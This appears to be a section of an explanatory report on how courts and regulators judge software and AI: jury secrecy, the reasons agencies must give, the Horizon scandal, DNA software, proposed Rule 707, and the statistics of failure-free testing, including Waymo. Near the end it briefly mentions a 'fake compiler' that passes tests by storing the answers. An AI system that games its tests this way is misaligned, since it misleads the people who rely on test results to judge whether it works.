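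They also explain why software regulators began inspecting companies' procedures. Engineers have never agreed on which measurements show that a program is dependable, and testing is less informative for software than for physical objects. A bridge that holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will hold 15, but a program that handles the inputs 10 and 20 correctly may still fail on 15. Since no practical number of tests could prove a program dependable, regulators looked for supporting evidence, and procedures were the easiest thing to inspect.

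They instead propose a standard that considers more than outcomes. Their example is the Darlington nuclear station in Ontario, the first in Canada with software to shut down its reactors. In 1988 the regulator was unsure whether to license it and, on the advice of the computer scientist David Parnas, asked for mathematical proofs that the code met its requirements. The proofs filled more than twenty large binders. The regulator's staff walked through them with the company and granted the licence, but ordered a complete redesign because the software would be too hard to maintain. METR's maintainers had the same complaint about many of the changes they turned down. The code worked, but they didn't want to be responsible for it.

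Certifying the product in this sense means examining its internal workings as well as its test results, but not how well organised the company was. A product can meet a standard's requirements and still not be something anyone should want. Canada, for example, eventually banned baby walkers altogether because even well-made ones were not safe enough.

Wassyng and colleagues accept that companies need a good process and dispute only how much a certifier should rely on it. They argue from principle and examples, and don't compare how often software failed under each kind of scheme. The case for relying on process is strongest when a program changes often, because a regulator can't repeat twenty binders of proofs for every monthly update and may have to trust the company's process in between.

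Drug regulators have a better reason to rely on process, because a factory keeps making the same tablet that worked in the trial. A software company's process produces a different program each time, so however good the process is, the new program has no successful trial behind it and someone still has to examine the program itself.

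## When does the law inspect reasoning, and when does it accept a bare result?

Courts demand reasons from judges, government agencies and expert witnesses, but they accept a jury's verdict without any. Since 2000, English criminal courts have also presumed that computers work properly, which helped the Post Office win convictions against hundreds of innocent people.

### Why juries give no reasons

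A criminal jury in England or the United States deliberates in private and returns a verdict of guilty or not guilty on each charge, and nobody may ask it to explain. The law applies its controls before the jury deliberates. Judges decide what evidence the jurors may hear and explain the law to them, lawyers can challenge biased jurors, and witnesses face cross-examination in public.

Rule 606(b) of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence stops jurors from testifying about their deliberations when someone challenges the verdict. In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), two jurors reported that others had drunk at lunch, used marijuana and cocaine, and slept through afternoons of the trial. The Supreme Court held that the rule barred their testimony. The Court feared that jurors would speak less freely if they expected to be questioned afterwards, and that losing parties would pester them for grounds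 to reopen the case.

The Court later made one exception in *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), holding that the right to a fair trial overrides the rule when a juror's statements show racial bias. In May 2026, the committee of judges and lawyers that drafts the evidence rules considered mentioning this exception in the rule's text and decided against it. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), members thought any such wording might weaken the policies behind jury secrecy.

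In England, it is a crime for jurors to disclose their deliberations. In 1994 the Court of Appeal learned that four jurors in a murder trial had used a ouija board to ask the victim who killed him, and it ordered a new trial. The court could look into this only because it happened in the hotel where the jury spent the night; the law would have kept it secret if it had happened in the jury room.

Unexplained verdicts are also defended on political grounds, because they let a jury refuse to enforce a law it finds unjust. In 1985 an English jury acquitted Clive Ponting, a civil servant who admitted leaking documents about the sinking of an Argentine warship, although the judge's directions had left him almost no defence. A jury that had to justify its verdict could hardly have done that. The same freedom has protected people whose crimes the local community approved of, including white men who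 killed black people in the American South.

Nobody knows how often juries are wrong, but for *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked the judges in 3,576 criminal trials how they would have decided. Judge and jury agreed about 78% of the time, and when they disagreed the jury was usually more lenient. Juries evidently don't decide at random, but a judge and jury who hear the same misleading evidence can agree and both be wrong.

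A judge who decides a case alone has to explain the decision. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (1999), experts disagreed about whether a flat had structural damage, and the trial judge said only that he preferred one side's evidence. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial. It held that the losing side needs to know why it lost so that it can decide whether to appeal, and that a judge who must write out reasons is more likely to reach a decision the evidence supports.

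Replacing a jury with a judge therefore gives the defendant an explanation. In Northern Ireland, which has held some trials without juries since 1973 because of the risk of intimidation, the judge must give reasons for a conviction and the defendant can appeal without permission. The British government also plans judge-only trials for long and complex fraud cases, though it has dropped wider cuts to jury trial. Law360 UK's *Gov't Keeps Judge-Only Trials For Complex Fraud Cases* reports that ministers justified the plan by the burden on jurors. They did not justify it by the value of giving reasons.

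### What has to make up for missing reasons

In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether an unexplained verdict can be fair. A court in Liège had tried Richard Taxquet and seven others over the 1991 murder of the politician André Cools. Of the 32 questions the judge put to the jury, four asked whether Taxquet was guilty of murder and attempted murder and whether he had planned each crime. The jury answered yes to all four, and he received a 20-year sentence.

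The European court did not require juries to give reasons. It held that the accused and the public must nevertheless be able to understand the verdict, and it named several things that can make this possible:

- directions from the judge about the law and the evidence
- precise questions that show which facts the jury accepted
- an appeal that can correct a wrong verdict

The court found unanimously that Taxquet's trial had been unfair. The questions put to the jury mentioned no particular act or piece of evidence and were much the same for his co-defendants, so he could not tell what had convinced the jury that he took part. He could appeal only on points of law.

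Six years later, in *Lhermitte v. Belgium*, the court considered another unexplained Belgian verdict and accepted it by ten votes to seven. Nobody disputed that Geneviève Lhermitte had killed her five children. The main question at trial was whether she was responsible for her actions, so a guilty verdict could only mean that the jury thought she was. But three psychiatrists had told the jury that she was unable to control herself, and she never learned why it disagreed with them.

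The safeguards in *Taxquet* help people understand what a jury decided but do not let them check how it got there. Precise questions can establish that the jurors believed a witness, but not whether they had good reason to. Belgium and France have since gone further than the court required by including a short statement of the main reasons with jury verdicts on serious crimes.

### Agencies must stand by the reasons they gave

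An American appeal court will usually uphold a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, since appeal judges can work out the law for themselves. But courts uphold a government agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. Congress gives certain choices to agencies, and a court that supplied a better reason for the decision would be making the choice in the agency's place.

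This rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought its shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was reviewing plans to reorganise it. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other investors, saying that earlier court decisions about managers' duties required this. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not require it. The SEC's lawyers also defended the order as based on the agency's experience with reorganisations, but the Court refused to consider a reason that was not in the order itself and sent the case back. The SEC then reached the same result, this time citing its experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

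The managers won their first case but gained nothing from it, though challengers often do better. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott studied what agencies did after courts sent decisions back to them, and reported in 1990 that challengers obtained major changes in about 40% of cases. Requiring better reasons therefore changes some results, but in the other cases agencies can meet the requirement by writing a better explanation.

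*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) shows how closely a court may read a regulator's explanation. American regulators had required new cars to protect passengers automatically, with either air bags or seat belts that fasten themselves. They cancelled the requirement in 1981, explaining that manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars, that most of these belts would be easy to detach, and that too many people would detach them.

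That reason to doubt the belts does not count against air bags, and the agency had never explained why it did not simply require air bags, so the Supreme Court rejected the cancellation. The Court required the agency to examine the relevant data and connect the facts to its choice, without deciding that air bags were worth their cost. It held that an agency fails if it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its evidence.

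Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that repeated court challenges led the same regulators to write fewer safety standards and rely on recalls instead. A recall is easier to defend in court because the agency only has to show that a particular car is defective. If they are right, the demand for good reasons pushed the agency away from preventing accidents and towards dealing with faults in cars already on the road.

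### A false reason for a census question

An agency can also give a good reason that isn't the real one. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Opponents believed the question would discourage immigrant households from answering, and that their areas would lose seats in Congress and federal money as a result.

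In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court first held, by five votes to four, that the reasons Ross gave for his decision were adequate. The Census Bureau had recommended getting the data from existing government records, but the evidence was mixed, and Ross was entitled to prefer a direct question.

The Court then looked at how the request had come about. Internal documents and officials' testimony showed that Ross had wanted a citizenship question since soon after he took office, and that his staff had looked for a department to request one. The Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Justice Department both declined. The Justice Department made the voting rights request only after Ross spoke to the attorney general, and it then refused to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data.

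A different five-to-four majority of the Court found the stated reason "contrived" and sent the decision back. The administration dropped the question soon afterwards. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

Anyone who read only Ross's memorandum would have accepted it, as the Court did in the first part of its judgment. Emails and testimony about his conduct exposed the pretext, but challengers seldom see such material. American courts normally review only the file the agency compiled, and they look into officials' motives only after a strong showing of bad faith. An official who wrote fewer emails might have succeeded. Looking for dishonesty also would not catch people who sincerely misdescribe their own reasons.

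### Testing experts by their method

Jurors are poorly equipped to judge scientific opinions, so American judges examine them before the jury hears them. The leading case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), concerned two boys with serious birth defects whose mothers had taken Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. More than 30 published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, had not found that the drug causes birth defects in people. The families' experts based their contrary opinion on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of the published data.

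Courts traditionally asked whether scientists generally accepted an expert's technique. The Supreme Court replaced this with a broader inquiry into whether the reasoning is scientifically valid, and told judges to look at the method, not the conclusion. A judge may consider whether the theory can be or has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the technique gives wrong answers, what standards control its use, and whether it is generally accepted.

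The Court soon had to qualify that instruction. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician who had smoked blamed his lung cancer partly on industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts cited a study in which infant mice developed tumours after large injections of PCBs. Studying animals is a respectable method, but the electrician was an adult with far less exposure, and the mice had a different kind of cancer. The Court held that methods and conclusions "are not entirely distinct", and that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion if the gap between it and the data is too great.

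Even when judges inspect a method under *Daubert*, they can consider its outcomes, because one of the factors is the method's error rate. Fingerprint examiners, for example, can't fully explain how they decide that two prints match, so Ulery and colleagues (2011) tested 169 of them on pairs of prints whose true source was known. The examiners wrongly matched prints from different people 0.1% of the time and wrongly excluded prints from the same person 7.5% of the time. A judge learns more from these rates than from an examiner's claim of long experience, although error rates may be higher in ordinary casework because the examiners in the study were volunteers who knew they were being tested.

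### The Post Office and the Horizon computer system

English criminal courts once required proof that a computer was working before they would consider what it produced, under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reprints the section. Prosecutors had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the computer's document inaccurate, and that the computer "was operating properly" or any fault had not affected the document.

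In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on reform of English law, recommended that Parliament repeal the section without replacing it. The Commission considered the rule impractical for increasingly complex computers, and believed that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by data entry mistakes. Parliament agreed, and from 2000 the courts presumed that a computer had worked correctly. A defendant can rebut the presumption. If there is evidence that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecutor must prove that it didn't.

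At about the same time, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, entered their sales and payments, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should have. If there was less in the safe, the Post Office demanded the difference and often prosecuted the sub-postmaster for theft or false accounting. Dillon's *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal* reports that more than 900 people faced wrongful cases based on Horizon.

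A fault found at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, shows how Horizon could create a false debt. In 2015 someone there scanned a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not close, so the user pressed the button three more times, and Horizon recorded another £8,000 each time. The accounts then showed £32,000 received, which made the branch appear £24,000 short although no money was missing. Fujitsu later found 112 similar cases going back to 2010, most of which the Post Office had corrected.

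An error like this is not "obvious" in the sense the Law Commission had in mind, because theft would produce the same shortfall. A sub-postmaster also could not easily rebut the presumption, because the records of Horizon's faults belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office, and the Post Office was also the prosecutor. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more information about the system before she was convicted. Shortly before the trial, the Post Office's lawyers had received a Fujitsu report on a bug in a newer version of Horizon that caused errors in branch accounts, but they did not disclose it.

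A system can handle millions of transactions correctly and still be too unreliable to justify convicting someone, because prosecutors look only at branches with a shortfall. Suppose 10,000 branches check their accounts at the end of a month and two show a shortfall, one caused by theft and the other by a software error. The software is right about 99.99% of the branches, but half the shortfalls are false.

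A court first examined Horizon thoroughly in a civil case, when Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, led a group of about 550 people who sued the Post Office. A computer expert for each side gave evidence. The experts went through Fujitsu's records of individual incidents and its log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing. They compiled a table of 29 possible bugs. In his judgment of December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser considered each one and whether it could have left a branch with a false balance.

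The judge found that the version of Horizon used until 2010 "was not remotely robust" and that its successor still had many faults. Fujitsu's staff could also add transactions to a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. The Post Office's expert had calculated that bugs were far too rare to explain the claimants' losses. The judge gave the calculation no weight because it depended on assumptions that nobody had justified.

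Few defendants could have paid for such an inspection. The Post Office settled the case for £57.75 million, of which the claimants' lawyers and funders took about £46 million. But the judgment led the Court of Appeal to overturn 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament to pass a law in 2024 cancelling hundreds more.

Section 69 might not have prevented the scandal, because courts had let it become a weak check. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills had been working. Fujitsu's employees would presumably have given the same assurance about Horizon, and one did in a statement prepared for the 2019 trial. Its wording was close to that of the repealed section, and the judge found that it came from a standard form. A useful rule would have to give the defence the error logs as well as an assurance that the system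 was working.

### Where English reform stands

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. It proposed that any change cover material that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the findings of fraud detection programs, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The ministry worried about the effect on the courts, because digital material now appears in a great many prosecutions and a rule like section 69 could require proof that every phone was working properly.

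The ministry also listed breathalyser readings among the things to leave out, which is hard to defend. A breathalyser calculates its reading from a measured signal, using software that can be wrong. When New Jersey's supreme court had experts read the code of one such device, they found an error that could affect drivers who gave a third breath sample. In 2008 the court allowed the device's continued use, with conditions that dealt with the error.

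Researchers at PROBabLE Futures (2025), a project on AI in criminal justice, responded that both section 69 and the presumption are out of date. Police and prosecutors now use systems that identify suspects from biometric data or draft witness statements, and their outputs are uncertain by design. Asking whether the computer was "operating properly" doesn't help much, since a face recognition system that is working properly will still sometimes identify the wrong person.

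Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called for urgent reform. It pointed out that a bug in the English court service's own computer systems had caused evidence to disappear or appear lost, and that the service had covered this up.

The call for evidence closed in April 2025. By late 2026, the ministry had still not published its promised summary of responses, the government that issued the call had left office, and the presumption remained in force.

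### What the defence found in a DNA program

Horizon was ordinary accounting software. Forensic programs are backed by experts, which should make them easier to question, but for years their developers and the laboratories that use them resisted showing anyone the code.

New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool for samples that contain DNA from several people, such as a swab from a gun that many people have handled. The program compares how probable the evidence is if the suspect's DNA is in the mixture with how probable it is if all the DNA comes from unknown people. It reports the result as a ratio, so 1,000 means the evidence is a thousand times more probable in the first case. The program calculates the ratio from DNA at multiple locations in the genome, and a location where the suspect's DNA fits the mixture badly lowers it.

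For about five years, courts refused defence requests to see how the program worked, while the laboratory used it in some 1,300 cases. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the laboratory to give the source code to the defence in a gun case. Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist working for the defence, found a function that was missing from the laboratory's published descriptions. Under certain conditions, it left whole DNA locations out of the calculation with no warning to the analyst. Prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence, and the judge later made the code public.

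The laboratory maintained that its program was sound. *The Right to Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Adams and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of the hidden function on samples from the laboratory's own validation study. The function had dropped data in 104 of 439 samples, or 24%, and tended to make people whose DNA was not in a sample look more like contributors. The case shows that a program can go through validation, an approval process and years of courtroom use before an outsider discovers what it calculates. It doesn't show that anyone went to prison because of the function, since a small shift in a ratio of a million would hardly matter.

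### Proposed Rule 707

Judge Caproni is now a member of the committee that has been trying to write an American rule on evidence from AI. The existing rule for experts, Rule 702, applies if an expert relies on an AI system and testifies about it. It doesn't clearly apply if a police officer who only pressed a button presents the output. The committee's answer was a new Rule 707, which would subject such output to the same four requirements as an expert's opinion. The party offering it would have to show that:

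- it will help the judge or jury decide the case
- it rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- it reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, with the Justice Department opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The public had until February 2026 to comment. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* supports the rule on the ground that AI output often works like expert testimony. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant.

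The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) feared that setting out how to admit machine evidence without an expert might encourage lawyers to do without one, the opposite of what the rule's drafters wanted. A witness at the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) hearing in January argued that requirements written for human experts don't translate well to models and algorithms, and that machines need their own standards. Many commenters also thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no problem yet to solve, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that prosecutors were already using AI output without experts.

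In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft to cover only "artificial intelligence" and to require advance notice to the other side, according to a report by its chair, Judge Jesse Furman. The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and studies that found a low error rate.

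Under the notes to the draft, a court should usually exclude a system's output when nobody can explain how the system reached it. The party offering the output can overcome this default if an expert describes how the developers trained the system and validation studies show that it is seldom wrong. The notes would have judges ask whether the tests resembled the case at hand, whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system, and whether the opponent had enough information about how it works. A court could therefore accept an unexplained result, but only if there was good evidence that the system had been right in many other cases.

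New York's DNA laboratory would have had trouble answering these questions, because it had not let outsiders evaluate its program. The questions probably would not have applied to Horizon. The draft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and a program that adds up a branch's transactions does none of these. English reformers want to cover accounting software because it caused the injustice they are responding to, whereas the American committee narrowed its rule to avoid covering too many ordinary machines.

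### After the October 2026 meeting

The committee decided not to put the revised draft out for comment before consulting technical and legal experts in the autumn, including on whether a rule was needed at all. LCJ, an association of companies and defence lawyers, urged the committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to consider what happens after a judge admits AI evidence, since the jury might then see the output with no expert for the other side to cross-examine.

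The meeting, held in Boston on 15 October, opened with a panel on deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings and images that look real. The committee has drafted a separate Rule 901(c) for them. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a policy lawyer from OpenAI doubted that any scientific method could detect AI images in future. A product manager from Meta told the committee that people can't distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material.

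If that is right, courts will have to judge a recording by its history. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, has listed eight kinds of fact that could justify an inquiry into whether something is fake. Brinsa counts at most two that concern what anyone can see or hear in the recording. The others include missing data about when and how someone made the file, and gaps in the record of who has had it since.

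There is little evidence so far that deepfakes are common in court. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, 15 had seen a party challenge a piece of evidence as a deepfake. The survey couldn't count fakes that nobody challenged. One judge mentioned a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated recordings, and a grand jury indicted someone over an event that never happened. The fabrication became public only when another court sentenced the informant. Nobody has established whether AI produced the recordings.

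The committee seems in no hurry with either rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project because of the burden on lawyers, how fast the technology is changing and how hard AI is to define. The parent committee must approve any new draft before the public can comment. It next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) already estimated that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect.

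Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks the committee chose the wrong model. In an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If a person had told the officer this, the hearsay rule would normally exclude it, because that person is not in court to answer questions. Bellin would extend the hearsay rule to AI statements and use its exceptions to decide which to admit.

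The committee had set the hearsay rule aside because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Bellin's proposal would exclude the output for that same reason, which would stop the worst cases sooner than a debate about reliable methods would. The exceptions would need care, however, because one of the oldest covers accounts like Horizon's. It admits records that a business keeps routinely, on the theory that the business has every reason to keep them accurately.

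## How many failure-free tests does it take to show that failures are rare?

To be reasonably sure that something fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 uses without a failure. The draft American evidence rule lets good validation studies make up for an unexplained result, so judges would need this arithmetic to apply it. Anyone who wants to approve a drug, a car or an AI agent because nothing has gone wrong so far needs it too.

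### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and one use doesn't affect the next. The chance that it gets through n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes, so we can look for the p at which a clean record would turn up only one time in 20:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n
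```

If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, n tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n failure-free tests. It is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower. The approximation is good even for short records. After 100 failure-free tests, it gives 3%, and the exact bound is 2.95%.

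Hanley and Lippman-Hand's paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* popularised the rule in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), at a time when some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

| Record without a failure | 95% upper bound | What could still happen at that rate |
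|---|---|---|
| 3,000 patients take a new drug | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 people harmed if 2 million take it |
| An AI agent passes a benchmark of 500 tasks | 1 in 167 | 6,000 failures a day if it handles a million tasks a day |
| The agent handles a million tasks in one day | 3 in a million | 3 failures a day |

A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing among 3,000 patients, which is one reason regulators keep adding warnings after approval. The rule also applies only to harms that almost never occur without the drug. Detecting an increase in something common, such as heart attacks, requires a control group and usually many more patients.

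The benchmark result depends on a perfect score. A single failure in 500 tasks raises the bound from 0.6% to about 0.9%.

Showing that the busy agent fails less than once a year would take about 1.1 billion clean tasks, or three years of work, so one clean day is far from enough. Someone would also have to notice every failure. If staff check a random 1,000 of the day's million tasks and find nothing wrong, n is 1,000, and the agent could still be failing 3,000 times a day.

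The rule can also be too pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the pessimism compounds when people combine several risks. Suppose a machine has ten parts and each has passed 1,000 tests. Adding up ten bounds of 0.3% gives 3%, but if the parts had a combined failure rate of 3%, at least one would almost certainly have failed a test. The correct bound on the combined rate is still 0.3%.

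### Why testing can't certify flight software

Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

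Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test for a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would have a mean time to failure of 10 hours divided by 10⁻⁹, or 10 billion hours. One copy would run for about 1.14 million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take about 114 years to produce a first failure. By the rule of three, failure-free testing would have to last three times as long to show that the requirement was met.

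Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways around this. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on fewer than one in 1,000 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

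The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about once in 3 billion hours. But if the versions share some weaknesses and fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal a single joint failure, and the engineers would think the system was hundreds of times safer than it is. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently, because separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

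Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone should expect after watching a program run for t hours without a failure. If that person initially considered all failure rates equally plausible, the chance of another s hours without a failure is t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without a failure, but only about a 0.1% chance of reaching a million.

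An observer who starts with more confidence in the program could reach a better figure, but mostly because of that confidence. In one example, an observer needs 1,000 hours without failure to conclude that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. But the observer must already have put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test adds only four percentage points.

The aviation software standard of the time dealt with this by setting no numerical failure rate for software. It required documented good practice instead, which Littlewood and Strigini called an "insufficient method of certification". Even so, *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under the standard. That claim excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, because the software did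 what its specification required. The specification let the software push the nose down based on readings from a single faulty sensor.

Levy and Perl want regulators to certify AI by setting an acceptable failure probability and testing whether a system meets it, without looking inside the system. Their method makes small random changes to an input, records the highest score the network gives any wrong answer each time, and fits a bell curve to those scores. The curve gives a probability for failures that never occurred in the test. This needs far fewer tests than counting failures, but its estimate of a very rare failure depends on the curve being right where there are no data, so Butler and Finelli's warning about extrapolation applies here too.

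Littlewood and Strigini revisited the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and denied that they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show. Faster computers now allow much longer tests in simulation, but these raise doubts about whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the outputs can be trusted.

### What 270 million driverless miles can show

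Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, publishes one of the largest safety records of any AI system. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in five urban areas. The cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same places.

Those rates come to about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Chance might shift a count of 182 by about 15% either way, which can't explain the gap. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures are about 3 and 58. A count of 3 is too small to show that the reduction is exactly 95%, but even if Waymo was lucky and the usual number is 9, that is still far below 58.

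The comparison with human drivers is a larger source of doubt than chance, because Waymo has to adjust the human figures for unreported crashes and for where its cars drive. An outside study also favours the cars, though less strongly. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million earlier miles and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, although the cars did worse in Austin.

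Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. The US has a little over 1 road death per 100 million miles driven. If Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles, so even a perfect record could barely show that they were better than average. The three or so severe crashes may include fatal ones, and if all three were fatal, the bound would rise to about 2.9. The large fall in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, but that inference relies on a surrogate endpoint.

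The figures also leave out freeways, where Waymo had driven too little for a comparison. In November 2026, three of its cars entered the same construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, and another appeared to try to bypass a highway patrol traffic break. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active work zones. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

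Even a much longer record might have given little warning. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a freeway construction closure once every 5 million miles. In 100 million freeway miles it would meet 20. Even if it handled all 20 correctly, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at closures would be 14%, because only the closures count toward n, however many miles of open road the car drives. An incursion in which nobody is hurt also wouldn't appear in the injury statistics.

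### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three rests on four assumptions, and the Waymo case strains most of them:

- The test cases come from the same mix as the cases in use, with no distribution shift. City streets contain few freeway closures, so a long clean record there gives no bound for freeways.
- The trials are independent. Three cars with the same software entered the same closure, so they were closer to one failure repeated than to three separate ones. Clean records have the same problem. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects. In the extreme case where all the tasks from a project succeed or fail together, n is 12 and a perfect score gives an upper bound of 22%.
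- The system stays the same. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many software releases, because splitting them up would leave too few miles for each. Strictly, every update sets n back to zero, since even a fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. If a company updates the million-task agent every 30 days, no version can ever earn a bound below 1 in 10 million.
- The system doesn't adapt to the test. A program that stores the answers, like the fake compiler, breaks this assumption.

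Most of these problems make the true bound higher than 3/n, and more testing of the same kind doesn't fix them. As well as considering its mileage, Waymo assesses each software release against a separate set of criteria before deployment, and this assessment uses evidence about process.

### Adding confidence in how the system was made

In Bayesian statistics, people start with a prior, which is what they believe before the test, and revise it using the results. Good design, careful review or a mathematical proof can justify a more favourable prior. But an expert can rarely give a full prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. The expert may only be able to say, "I'm 90% confident that this program has no dangerous faults."

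Conservative Bayesian inference accepts such partial statements and assumes the worst about everything the expert left open. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) laid the groundwork for the method.

Take the expert who is 90% confident that a program never fails. Before any tests, the worst possibility is that the other 10% of cases are programs that always fail, so the conservative chance of failure on the next run is 10%. Now suppose the program passes 1,000 tests. A program that always failed is no longer a possibility, and one that fails once in a million runs would do little harm. The worst remaining possibility is a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, low enough to get through the tests by luck but high enough to matter:

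```
Chance that such a program passes 1,000 tests:  0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37
Chance that the program is faulty after all:    (0.1 × 0.37) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 0.04
Chance that the next run fails:                 0.04 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000
```

Someone with no opinion to begin with would put that chance at about 1 in 1,000, so the expert's confidence lowers the estimate a great deal. That confidence is also easy to overstate, because few people can tell whether their own is 90% or 99%. If the expert says 99% instead of 90%, the estimate falls to about 1 in 270,000, roughly what it would be after ten times as many tests.

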